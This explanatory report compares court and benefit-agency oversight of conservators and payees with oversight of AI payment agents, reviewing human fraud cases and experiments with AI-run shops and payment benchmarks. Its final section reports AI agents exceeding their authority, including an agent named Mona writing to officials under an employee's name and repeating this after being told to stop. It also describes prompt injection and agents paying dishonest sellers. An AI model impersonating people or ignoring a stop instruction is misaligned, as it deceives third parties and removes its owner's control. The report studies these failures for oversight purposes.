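# Overseeing AI agents that manage money: lessons from conservators and benefit payees

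## Conservators, benefit payees and AI agents that handle money

American law has long provided for others to manage the money of people who cannot do so themselves because of dementia, a brain injury or their age. A court may appoint a conservator to look after the property of a person it finds unable to manage it. The Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, may send someone's benefits to a representative payee, who spends them for that person. Companies have begun to offer AI payment agents to people who could manage their own money but would rather not. An AI payment agent is an AI system that may make payments and purchases, or move or invest money, for a user without the user approving every step.

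Each arrangement has an owner, the person whose money it is, and a manager, the person or AI system with authority over the money. Courts and benefit agencies have tried for decades to catch managers who steal or waste the owner's money. They have used written accounts, audits, insurance, home visits and criminal prosecution, with mixed results. Whether any of these methods would work on AI agents depends on how much the arrangements have in common.

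### Conservators

Some states call a conservator a "guardian of the estate". A guardian of the person instead makes decisions about someone's care and daily life. *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the National Center for State Courts, gives examples of people who come under these arrangements: an elderly parent with Alzheimer's disease, a stroke patient, a young adult with a brain injury and a child harmed by medical malpractice.

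A conservator is a fiduciary, someone who must by law act for another's benefit, with loyalty and care. Loyalty means not using the position for private gain, so a conservator may not borrow the owner's savings or sell the owner's house cheaply to a cousin. Care means handling the money as a sensible person would, such as by paying the property tax on time. A conservator can fail in either duty while meeting the other, and an honest but disorganised daughter may lose her father as much money as a thief would.

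Minnesota's procedure is a fair example of how a case runs. Someone files a petition, and a judge holds a hearing on whether the person needs a conservator. Within 60 days, the new conservator files an inventory of what the person owns. Every year after that, the conservator files an accounting of income, spending and balances, entering each transaction into an online system that the courts run. The inventory gives the court a starting figure. That figure plus the year's income, minus the year's spending, should match what the bank holds. If it doesn't, either money is missing or the report is wrong.

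That sum works only if the owner's money is kept separate. New Mexico requires separate accounts for conservatorships and forbids commingling, or mixing the owner's money with the manager's or other owners' money. If a son's wages and his mother's pension go into the same account, the bank statement doesn't show whose money paid for a car.

Most conservators are relatives with little training. Professionals handle about a third of Minnesota's cases. The state counts anyone with three or more cases outside their own family as a professional, and it did not require professionals to have a licence when Boyko and colleagues wrote.

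No one can say with confidence how much money American conservators hold. Minnesota has figures for its own conservators because of its online system. In 2015 they filed 5,575 accounts with total assets of $909 million, or about $163,000 an account. Real estate made up $312 million of the total. Boyko and colleagues found that most state courts had trouble even counting their active cases. Judges in New Mexico had tracked overdue reports with simple spreadsheets, index cards or handwritten lists. Court staff there later had to go through more than 24,000 closed files to check whether the money's owner was still alive and the case should be open. The federal government pays for work on child abuse and domestic violence, but it gave the courts no money for work on conservatorships.

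### Benefit payees

SSA's programme is much larger, and SSA has figures for it. In fiscal 2024, about 5.7 million payees managed roughly $81.4 billion a year for about 7.7 million beneficiaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025). Just over half of those beneficiaries were children. The average is about $10,600 a year per beneficiary, so most payees are handling small sums for expenses such as rent and groceries.

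SSA itself decides who needs a payee. It treats nearly all children as needing one, along with adults whom a court has found legally incompetent. It presumes that all other adults can manage their own benefits until information suggests otherwise. Staff may then consider medical evidence, such as a doctor's statement, and lay evidence, such as their own observations in a face-to-face interview or accounts from family and friends. They assess whether the person can manage the benefits or direct someone else to do so. A man who cannot get to the bank but can tell his neighbour which bills to pay should not need a payee under this test. Anyone who disagrees with the finding may appeal to the agency.

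In fiscal 2024, family members were the payees for over 85% of beneficiaries who had one. Organisations, such as charities and local government agencies, made up less than 1% of payees but served about 10% of these beneficiaries, since one organisation can act for many people.

A payee must spend the benefits on the beneficiary's current needs (food, housing, clothing, medical care, small comforts) and save the rest for the beneficiary's future. The payee keeps records of both and tells SSA about changes that could affect the payments, such as a new job, a move or a marriage. Many payees also report to SSA once a year, though the law exempts some close relatives. Most payees may not charge for the work, and most need no training. SSA defines misuse as spending the money on anything other than the beneficiary's use and benefit, including theft and unauthorised fees. A payee who misuses benefits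 must repay them, and a court may add a fine or prison.

A payee has authority only over the benefits, whereas a conservator's authority can cover all of the owner's property. Holding one role also does not automatically give someone the other. SSA does not automatically choose a person's guardian as payee, or the holder of their power of attorney (a document authorising one person to act for another).

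The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a similar programme for people who receive its benefits. In fiscal 2025 it served nearly 103,000 of them, who received almost $2.8 billion, according to the VA inspector general's *Review of the Fiduciary Program's Misuse Allegation Process* (2026). VA calls the managers fiduciaries. Before appointing one, it must notify the owner and allow at least 60 days for new evidence or a request for a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The VA Fiduciary Program* (2025). Staff at six regional hubs then check on the owner and fiduciary through periodic field examinations. With some exceptions, fiduciaries must keep the money in a separate account. Those who manage more than $25,000 of VA funds must usually buy a surety bond, under which an insurer pays the owner if the manager causes a loss.

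### What AI payment agents do in late 2026

Investing has gone furthest in letting AI agents handle money. In May 2026 the online broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside services. The customer opens a separate trading account for the agent and puts money into it, and the agent can trade only with that money. The customer is notified of every trade, can watch a live feed of the agent's activity, and can disconnect the agent with a button.

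Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. The Information reported that they were mostly experimenting, and that some seemed to use the agents more for research than for trading. By late September the number had passed 150,000, and Robinhood then offered all of its roughly 29 million customers a ready-made agent that runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, explained that the customer types an instruction in plain English, such as an order for $200 of Ford stock, or sets up a "Loop", which can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. The accounts open by September equalled only about half of one per cent of Robinhood's customers, but agents of various kinds were already making nearly 30 million transactions a day on its platform. The brokers eToro and Public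 and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

For shopping, Robinhood gives the agent its own virtual credit card. The customer sets a spending limit and chooses whether to approve each purchase. In the company's examples, the agent buys a pair of trainers if the price falls below $300 and spends no more than $50 on ingredients for a cake. By default, the agent never sees the number of the customer's main card. The agent could presumably pay phone and electricity bills the same way if the companies accept cards.

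Paying bills or making transfers from a bank account is harder, because the large banks object. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that within one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money. They still let authorised connections read balances. Schwab was turning away Muse, an agent from Meta, dozens of times a week. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) names two more agents that are moving into consumer finance, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots. JPMorganChase and Schwab are bringing out their own tools, so the objection is to other companies' agents more than to automation.

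OpenAI began with read-only access. In May 2026 it let some American subscribers link ChatGPT to accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. The chatbot could analyse balances and upcoming bills but could not move money (Quartz, 2026). There is an audience for more. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* reports that over 200 million people a month were already using ChatGPT for budgeting and planning.

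CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that major American banks have found outside agents operating in customers' accounts despite the banks' ban. In many cases the customer had shared a username and password, against the bank's terms. Banks designed their fraud defences for human users, as speakers warned in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An agent can therefore pay bills from a bank account today if the bank fails to notice it, but it needs a bank-approved route to do so with permission.

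### Why the owner cannot easily watch

A court appoints a conservator because the owner cannot manage her own affairs, so she is unlikely to be able to follow the conservator's accounts. A small child whose benefits go to a payee is no better able to check how the payee handles the money.

The user of an AI payment agent may be able to read a bank statement, but she took on the agent to stop thinking about payments, and checking each one would defeat that purpose. The agent's speed also makes oversight harder. Robinhood warns in its risk notice that trading by AI agents "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". In all these arrangements, the manager or the company behind it has more information than the owner about where the money went, and the owner is the first to bear the loss. Economists call this the principal–agent problem.

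The law has a judge, SSA or a VA hub oversee conservators and payees, whereas Robinhood leaves oversight of AI agents to the customer. Under its May terms, customers must review the account's activity and make sure the agent is operating as intended, and they assume all the risk of the orders it places. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. In practice, this leaves only the customer with a duty to monitor the agent, even though the customer delegated the job to avoid that work. It is still unsettled who is legally liable for an agent's mistakes.

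### Where the comparison breaks down

A conservatorship takes away a person's authority over her money, and she needs a court's permission to get it back. The user of an AI agent only lends that authority. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), which studies who should control agents inside online accounts, defines the power to delegate as revocable and limited in scope: the agent can do only what the user could already do by hand, and the user can end its access. Much of the court procedure therefore looks unnecessary for a capable adult, who can dismiss her agent without a hearing. But the right to dismiss it does little for her until she notices that something is wrong, and some users will lose the ability to notice as they age. SSA has a procedure for asking whether a person can still manage, but an agent set up by a healthy woman of 70 could still be paying her bills when she is 85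 without anyone having asked.

AI agents have a clear advantage over conservators in record-keeping. A conservator may write up a whole year from receipts and memory, while an AI agent can log each instruction, each page it reads and each payment as it happens. Robinhood says that its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. Most judges cannot check a conservator's work that way. But a company usually holds the agent's log, and even a complete list of payments does not show whether they were good for the owner of the money.

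AI agents also differ from payees in how widely a single flaw can spread. America's 5.7 million payees are separate people and organisations, and they mostly go wrong independently of one another. One AI model may act for millions of users, and any flaw in it is then present in every copy. Roberts raises a version of this worry about markets, in which trading agents move into or out of the same asset together. But a provider (the company that offers the agent) can also test one system very thoroughly and correct every copy in a day, far faster than anyone could retrain all of Minnesota's conservators.

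Human managers steal because they want or need the money. An AI agent has no debts or rent to pay, so it lacks that motive, but it also has no house to sell to repay the owner and cannot be deterred by prison. Any repayment has to come from a person or a company, and the company may have interests of its own. For example, Robinhood plans to charge customers for most of its ready-made agents by the amount of text the models process, so a busier agent costs the customer more. By contrast, SSA bars most payees from charging anything, and VA generally limits a fiduciary's fee to 4% of the monthly benefit.

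Finally, an AI agent receives its instructions as text, and it also reads a lot of text that its user did not write. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in an invoice, an email or a web page, and the model may act on it as if the user had given it. Human payees fall for false invoices too, but a trick that fools one payee may well fail on the next. A hidden command that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others.

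### A hypothetical case

Suppose a retired woman has $60,000 in savings, $2,400 a month in income and $2,100 a month in regular bills. She is legally capable but tired of keeping track of due dates, so she has let an AI payment agent pay her bills. No court found that she needed a manager, and no agency chose the agent. She can withdraw her permission at any time.

In a normal month she has $300 left over. If the agent overpays by $300 each month, through duplicate subscriptions and inflated invoices, her balance does not fall, so no payment bounces and no overdraft notice comes. Her savings stop growing, and after a year she is $3,600 poorer than she should be. She would discover this only by comparing each payment with its bill. A single transfer to a fraudster could instead take the whole $60,000. She would notice that, but too late, and at $300 a month she would need more than sixteen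 years to save the sum again. A limit that applies before the money leaves would help in that case. Such a limit belongs in a mandate, a recorded permission that states what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when.

A conservator in Minnesota would have to give the court an inventory of her $60,000 in savings within 60 days and a report of every payment within about a year. A payee would have to keep records of how he spent her benefits and produce them if SSA asked. If the savings were VA money, her fiduciary would normally have to buy a bond, because the savings exceed $25,000. With the AI agent, she has whatever limits she set at the start and a feed of its activity, which helps only while she keeps reading it.

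## How conservators and payees stole despite existing checks

Conservators and payees work under more supervision than the retired woman's AI agent, but some have stolen for years anyway. In the five main cases below, a court, a benefit agency or both supervised the manager. In at least four of them, an employee, a journalist or a landlord exposed the abuse before the court or agency did.

### Ayudando Guardians, New Mexico

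Ayudando Guardians, a non-profit company in Albuquerque, acted as guardian or conservator for some clients and received VA or SSA benefits on behalf of others. It had about 1,400 clients in July 2017, according to NASGA's *Guardianship company closed, U.S. Marshals Service says* (2017), a page from a campaign group against guardian abuse. Fewer than 200 were thought to be guardianship or conservatorship clients. For most of the rest, Ayudando probably only managed their benefits, which doesn't require court approval.

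Susan Harris founded the company in 2004 and owned 95% of it. Sharon Moore, the chief financial officer, owned the other 5%. The board consisted of Harris, her husband, her son, and Moore.

On paper, the company had several overseers. Courts supervised its conservatorships. VA required separate accounts and a yearly accounting for each client, with bank statements attached. SSA required the company to carry insurance against theft by its own staff. Harris sent the state's Office of Guardianship a proposal that falsely described her son as a nationally certified guardian.

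According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2017), Harris and Moore set up the bank accounts so that only they could check balances or move money. They transferred clients' money into two pooled accounts, "Petty Cash" and "Client Reimbursement", and used these to pay the family's American Express bill every month. The card paid for cruises and other holidays. The group also spent about $305,000 of clients' money on university basketball, including a private box at the arena. When a client's account ran low, they refilled it with other clients' money.

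Moore hid the losses by sending VA forged bank statements. She reported that one client had $483,151 when the account held $2,842. The indictment lists ten such reports from 2016, which together claimed about $1.78 million for accounts that held about $72,000. VA had asked for the right document but got it from Moore instead of the bank. The retired woman would have the same problem if she only checked her balance in her agent's app.

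The fraud lasted from November 2006 to July 2017. *Part-owner and chief financial officer of Ayudando Guardians sentenced to 20 years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, calls it an $11 million scheme, though the court's money judgment against Harris was $6.8 million. A judge identified 969 victims.

The theft at Ayudando Guardians ended because several employees noticed irregularities and went to the FBI, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Ayudando Guardians victims get $4.9 million*. Five years earlier, an accountant for the firm had realised that the owners were using it as "a family ATM", but he signed an agreement with a lawyer for Ayudando and did not alert the authorities. An editorial in the Albuquerque Journal (2021) complained that the courts, the state guardianship agency, SSA and VA had never worked out what was going on.

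US marshals took over the company on the day prosecutors announced the first indictment, and closed its office six weeks later. All four board members pleaded guilty. Harris and her husband then skipped their sentencing hearing and fled to Oklahoma, where marshals caught them. A judge sentenced Harris to 47 years in prison and her husband to 15, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico (*Albuquerque couple sentenced to federal prison in Ayudando Guardians case*). Moore received 20 years and Harris's son almost six.

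They had spent so freely that seized assets yielded only $138,767 for the victims. SSA had required insurance, but the insurer refused to pay, so the government sued it in 2022 and settled for $4.9 million. A court made that money available to the government in July 2025, eight years after the company closed (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, *$4.9 Million Secured for Victims of Ayudando Guardians Fraud Scheme*, 2025).

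### April Parks, Nevada

April Parks ran a private guardianship business in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. She was often the guardian of 50 to 100 people at a time and controlled their money, property and medical care. The county's family court appointed her based partly on medical records showing that a person needed a guardian. The court also required yearly accounts and had to approve her fees.

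But the court had lost track of its cases. It listed 8,737 adult guardianships as open in May 2015, according to the Nevada Supreme Court's *Final Report* (2016). By September 2016 it counted 2,805, even though about 65 new cases arrived each month. Presumably thousands of the "open" guardianships had ended without anyone closing the file. According to NASGA (2016), a judge's review found that about 850 of 3,800 active cases lacked the required yearly accounts. Most of the lapses came from relatives who did not know they had to file reports, so a missing report was weak evidence of theft.

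Parks did file reports, but prosecutors said that many were false. She overcharged in small amounts, many times over. She billed for court filings, trips to the bank and services that her business had not provided, according to the Associated Press (2017). She also charged extra for home visits to deliver holiday gifts. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* puts the total at roughly $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, an average of about $3,700 each. That is close to what a year of small overpayments would cost the retired woman.

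The court checked Parks largely against papers she had supplied. Of the 212 charges against Parks herself, 132 were for perjury or filing false documents. According to KTNV's *CONTACT 13*, a local television investigation, some of the medical records were also fraudulent.

The charged amounts may understate the damage. The indictment put the loss of Rudy North and his wife at $1,300, but North said the guardianship had cost him more than $1 million in assets and that Parks sold nearly all the couple's possessions after moving them out of their home. Another client, Weinstock, told a judge that Parks claimed to have bought him thousands of dollars' worth of clothes, but that in six years he got one pair of sneakers, two pairs of slippers and a few clothes that didn't fit. An auditor might have found the clothing bill plausible, since only Weinstock knew what had arrived. The judge ordered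 Parks to return $22,000 in fees to his account because the court had never approved them, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada*.

KTNV and the Review-Journal publicized the problems in early 2015. Until then, police had rarely investigated guardians because they saw complaints about guardians as a matter for the courts. Parks left Nevada in 2016, abandoning dozens of clients to the county's public guardian, and a grand jury indicted her in March 2017. She later pleaded the equivalent of no contest. A judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered almost $560,000 in restitution, the Las Vegas Sun reported. Her office manager received 7 to 18 years.

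The county court hired an investigator and a compliance officer, opened a hotline and moved guardianship cases from a hearing master to judges. A state commission recommended a lawyer for everyone facing guardianship, and auditors to examine accounts and fee requests where needed. It also recommended that judges give specific reasons whenever they required neither a bond nor a blocked account. The commission's permanent successor was still meeting in August 2026.

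### Terri Hauge, Minnesota

Terri Hauge's law licence was suspended in 1995. She then went into business as a court-appointed guardian and conservator, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Loses License, Gets OK to Run Guardian Business*. She and a partner, Terrance Larpenteur, ran Estate Resources, a company that managed the finances of 200 vulnerable adults.

The courts that appointed Hauge's firm were also supposed to supervise it. As late as 2010, conservators submitted their accounts mostly on paper, sometimes with boxes of receipts. Boyko told the US Senate's aging committee that the local staff who reviewed them often lacked auditing skills. Courts kept using Hauge's firm even after complaints about its work. The firm collapsed in 2009, but court records had shown signs of trouble as far back as 2000, according to NASGA's *Unfit to be a Lawyer, Yet a Guardian for 200* (2011).

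Less is known about how Hauge took the money than about how Harris and Parks did. She pleaded guilty to theft in connection with $53,000 missing from the estate of an Edina man who had died in 2003. In late 2010 prosecutors in Rice County also charged her with stealing $68,000 from ten vulnerable adults while ignoring their needs. Investigators said one of the adults, a mentally ill man, was living in squalor when help came.

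A Rice County judge sentenced her to 365 days in jail for theft and perjury, the Star Tribune reported. She was already serving 270 days for the theft in Hennepin County. Larpenteur received 180 days.

Each county court saw only its own cases, so a conservator who lost one court's trust could keep her clients in other counties. Boyko described a professional conservator, possibly Hauge, whom one Minnesota county caught exploiting clients in 2005. The county did not know that she was also exploiting clients in two others.

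Minnesota has since set up a central audit programme, and one of the early cases it uncovered was much simpler than the Hauge case. Auditors noticed that spending from a man's account had risen 58% in a year and that the charges included purchases at a beachwear shop. The Star Tribune reported that the court replaced his daughter, Donna Hellman, as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746. She later received two years' probation for financial exploitation. A Hennepin County judge told the newspaper that most problems in conservatorships come from misunderstandings, so neither case should be taken as typical.

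### Henry's Turkey Service, Iowa

Henry's Turkey Service, a company from Goldthwaite, Texas, supplied men with intellectual disabilities to a turkey processing plant in Iowa. The company was their employer, landlord and caretaker, and also the payee for their Social Security benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The men lived in a bunkhouse that the company had used since the 1970s.

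SSA's rules for payees, the minimum wage and the state's licensing of care homes should all have protected the men. But the company was on both sides of nearly every transaction. It held the men's benefits as their payee and billed them for room, board and care as their landlord and caretaker.

The company paid each man $65 a month, even when its own time sheets showed that he had worked more than 40 hours a week. Claims Journal's *Texas Company to Pay $1.7M to Iowa Workers* (2011) quotes the Labor Department as saying that the company chose $65 because it was the most a man could earn in cash without reducing his Social Security benefits. Keeping wages low therefore protected the benefits, which went to the company. The company raised its charges for room, board and care each year but kept the wage the same.

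Many of the men had lived in Iowa for 20 years or more before anyone intervened. The Des Moines Register reported that the bunkhouse seemed to be an unlicensed care centre whose residents earned about 41 cents an hour. A state fire marshal closed the bunkhouse soon afterwards, in February 2009, according to Courthouse News Service.

No one has published a separate figure for the benefits the men lost. In 2012 a federal judge awarded 32 of them $1.37 million in back wages after finding that the company had improperly taken fees out of both their pay and their Social Security cheques. It was the third judgment of more than $1 million against the company (Insurance Journal, *Iowa Judge*, 2012). The next year a jury awarded the men $240 million for abuse and discrimination, but the judge had to cut this to $1.6 million because the law capped damages from a company of that size at $50,000 per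 worker (Insurance Journal, *Cap Forces Judge to Slash Landmark $240M EEOC Verdict to $1.6M*, 2013).

### Linda Weston, Philadelphia

Linda Weston looked for people with mental disabilities who had lost touch with their families. She and her accomplices persuaded them to move in, and she then became their payee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The group held people captive in closets, basements and attics, and moved between Philadelphia, Texas, Virginia and Florida.

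By 2010, SSA was screening payees by comparing applicants' names and Social Security numbers with lists of prisoners, fugitive felons and parole violators. This check can identify a wanted criminal, but it does not show how a payee treats the beneficiary at home. A payee's report of spending on "food and housing" would not reveal that the beneficiary was being kept in a locked closet. Weston had also chosen victims whose relatives were unlikely to ask questions. To discover the abuse, someone would have had to see the beneficiaries in person, preferably without Weston present.

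The scheme lasted about ten years, until October 2011, when a landlord found four adults locked in a boiler room and called the police. The Independent reported that Weston had collected about $212,000 in Social Security payments. She pleaded guilty in September 2015 to charges including racketeering and hate crimes, and received life plus 80 years in prison. The judge also ordered her to repay SSA $273,463, which the Northeast Times (2015) said she clearly never could. An accomplice, Jean McIntosh, received 40 years.

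An official from SSA's inspector general called it the office's "most appalling example" of payee fraud and abuse. This case and the one in Iowa helped lead Congress to pass a 2018 law that expanded reviews of payees.

### Smaller and more recent cases

Thefts by relatives rarely attract much attention. A Nevada man, Yohannes Habtemicael, became guardian of his elderly father and took more than $88,000 of his money. He was sentenced to 2 to 10 years in prison, according to *Attorney General Laxalt Joins National Elder Fraud Sweep Announcement* (Nevada Attorney General's Office, 2018). In Guam, Joseph Wusstig was payee for his wife, and after she died he unlawfully received $58,248 in disability benefits meant for her. He was sentenced to six months, according to a recent bulletin from SSA OIG (the agency's inspector general). SSA relied on him to report her death, though he gained by hiding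 it.

Laci Silgjord, a former police officer in Minnesota, met a 78-year-old through her police work and four months later told a bank that she was the victim's fiduciary, though she had no legal authority over anyone's money. The bank let her into the accounts, according to *Attorney General Ellison's office charges former police officer* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023). After the victim died, she tried to inherit the whole estate. The state won a conviction for financial exploitation in May 2025. Banks face a similar problem when an AI agent logs in with a customer's password, because they must judge whether the customer gave it permission and for what.

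### The 2010 review of guardian abuse

*Guardianships* (2010), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares a larger set of cases, 20 in all, from 15 states and the District of Columbia. In these cases, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. To find them, GAO staff searched the previous 15 years for guardians whom a court or regulator had found guilty or liable. They concentrated on professionals, agencies with many clients and relatives who had caused large losses, and also considered location, the number of victims and whether federal money was involved.

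In 6 of the 20 cases, courts had not screened the guardian properly. An Iowa court put a man in charge of an estate worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the federal government had filed a $25,783 tax lien against him five years earlier. In 12 cases, courts failed to oversee the guardian after appointing them. One Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and the court's examiners told the family they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the problem.

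Courts and federal agencies failed to share information in 11 cases. In one, VA suspended payments to a North Carolina guardian after he missed his yearly accounts two years in a row. It reinstated him once he sent them in, without warning the local court. He took $332,730 over 14 years from the person whose money he managed. VA noticed the late accounts, which were easy to spot, but missed the theft.

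Colleagues sometimes noticed problems that the overseers missed. A lawyer in the District of Columbia left her conservatorship work to a secretary, who forged the lawyer's signature on 34 cheques from one elderly woman's account. After the secretary disappeared, the secretaries who replaced her pointed out problems with the account. The lawyer decided they were incompetent and fired them one after another.

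GAO also tested how four states certified guardians. Its investigators applied under two invented identities, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, the other with a dead person's Social Security number. Both applicants met the requirements in every state. But GAO had picked these four from 13 state programmes because they did not require fingerprint checks or long training, so the result shows the risk in lax programmes but is weak evidence about the other nine.

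None of this shows how common theft is. To calculate a rate, GAO would have needed the number of guardians who steal and the total number of guardians, and it had neither. It found hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010, but an allegation is not proof, and no organisation was counting guardianships nationally. GAO's 20 cases also leave out honest guardians and thieves who were not caught. The oversight failures in 12 of those cases therefore do not mean that courts neglect 60% of guardianships. To estimate that share, GAO would have had to examine honest guardians too, some of whom may have had equally careless courts. Gurnon's *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard* reports that GAO returned to the subject in 2016 and again found that the national extent of abuse was unknown.

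The cases above have the same limit, since prosecutors and journalists publicise the worst ones. These cases are more useful for seeing where a check can fail.

| Case | Check in place | What was missing or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Ayudando Guardians | Yearly statements to VA, with bank records attached | Copies of the records direct from the bank |
| April Parks | Yearly accounts and court approval of fees | Proof that the billed services had taken place |
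| Terri Hauge | Supervision by each county's court | Her suspended law licence and repeated complaints |
| Donna Hellman | Audit of the conservator's accounts | Nothing: the auditors caught her |
| Henry's Turkey Service | SSA's rules on how payees spend benefits | A payee independent of the men's employer and landlord |
| Linda Weston | Comparison of payees with lists of prisoners and fugitives | A private meeting with the beneficiaries |
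| Joseph Wusstig | The payee's duty to report changes | Prompt word of the death from someone other than the payee |
| Laci Silgjord | The bank's control over access to accounts | Proof of her legal authority |
| North Carolina guardian | VA's requirement to file yearly accounts | A warning from VA to the court |

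## How AI agents have mishandled money

Unlike Harris, Parks and Weston, who took other people's money because they wanted it, AI agents have usually lost or misspent money for other reasons. Their failures fall into five kinds. An agent may make an error, such as ordering the same goods twice. It may do something the owner never permitted. An outsider may deceive it. It may favour a seller, or its own provider, at the owner's expense. Or it may report falsely to the owner or somebody else.

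Most of the evidence comes from experiments, some with real money and some with simulated money. Companies replace their models every few months, so a result from 2025 is weak evidence about an agent on sale in December 2026.

### A test of payments

The newest experiment is also the closest to bill-paying. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 current models 80 tasks each. In every task the agent had a small budget, bought data from simulated sellers and filed an expense report. The payments were real, in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, but many were for a cent or less. Dishonest sellers quoted more than their listed price, asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, posed as someone else or delivered the wrong thing. A program compared each agent's payments with the quotes, the deliveries and the expense report.

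The agents failed 175 of 960 attempts, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller quoted above the list price, they paid in 60 of 343 cases. Results differed greatly between models, as the table shows for seven of the twelve. The last column adds the price of the data to the list price of running the model.

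| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a payment or budget error | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 26 | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 25 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 26 | $0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | 20 | $1.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 | $0.28 |
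| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 | $0.07 |

Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors, while its predecessor made them on four tasks. But companies sell cheap models alongside their best ones, and a user may not know which model her agent runs on. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while its Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which also operates the gateway that the models ran through, and they ran each task only once per model. Their scoring also sometimes looks odd. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused to pay a seller $0.001 a second time, bought the same document elsewhere for $0.010, and passed. Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed, though it spent less overall. Paying twice was cheaper only because the document cost a tenth of a cent. It would be a costly habit with a $150 electricity bill, and the retired woman could lose $300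 a month to duplicate charges and inflated invoices without noticing.

### Plain errors

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. That single payment was more than four times the retired woman's savings.

The other well-documented errors are smaller and come from tests by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. With a budget of about $21,000, Mona hired staff, arranged the electricity and ordered supplies, while human baristas made the coffee. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which relied on Associated Press reporting.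 Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu.

The purchases are well established, but the explanation for them comes from an employee of the operator, Andon Labs. The employee suspected that Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too small, so Mona forgot an order once the record of it dropped out of the window.

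The gloves are better evidence that Mona mishandled money than the café's losses or lack of customers, since plenty of cafés run by people also fail. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's running costs matched or exceeded the revenue.

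Luna, an agent based on Claude that runs an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco, started with $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who said that screens in the shop showed $60,000 left after about five months. The reporter found nobody else in the shop and little worth buying. In August Luna dismissed a human employee, partly for charging snacks to the shop's card.

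Better routines seem to reduce simple errors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which Andon Labs helped to set up. The AI shopkeeper, Claudius, first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also showed Claudius what each item had cost and made it research prices and delivery times before answering customers. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped. Anthropic changed the model and the routines together, so its figures don't show how much each helped, but the company counted the routines among its most useful changes.

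The human counterpart is the honest but disorganised relative, who is probably more common than one who steals. A daughter who had bought 3,000 gloves for her father would remember doing so, but an agent may have no memory of its past orders without a written list.

### Exceeding the mandate

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, warned in December 2025 about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and instead loses it on a leveraged bet. The real cases so far are stranger and have cost less.

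The AI agent Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected them to answer a human faster. Someone told it to stop, but it then did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The repetition is worrying because an owner might reasonably assume that telling her agent to stop is enough.

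Claudius also made promises it had no authority to make. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to fix a price for onions months ahead, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Colleagues pointed out the problem each time, and the agents backed down. Neither promise could have led directly to a payment, because Anthropic had given Claudius no access to a payment system and it had to ask a human before buying anything.

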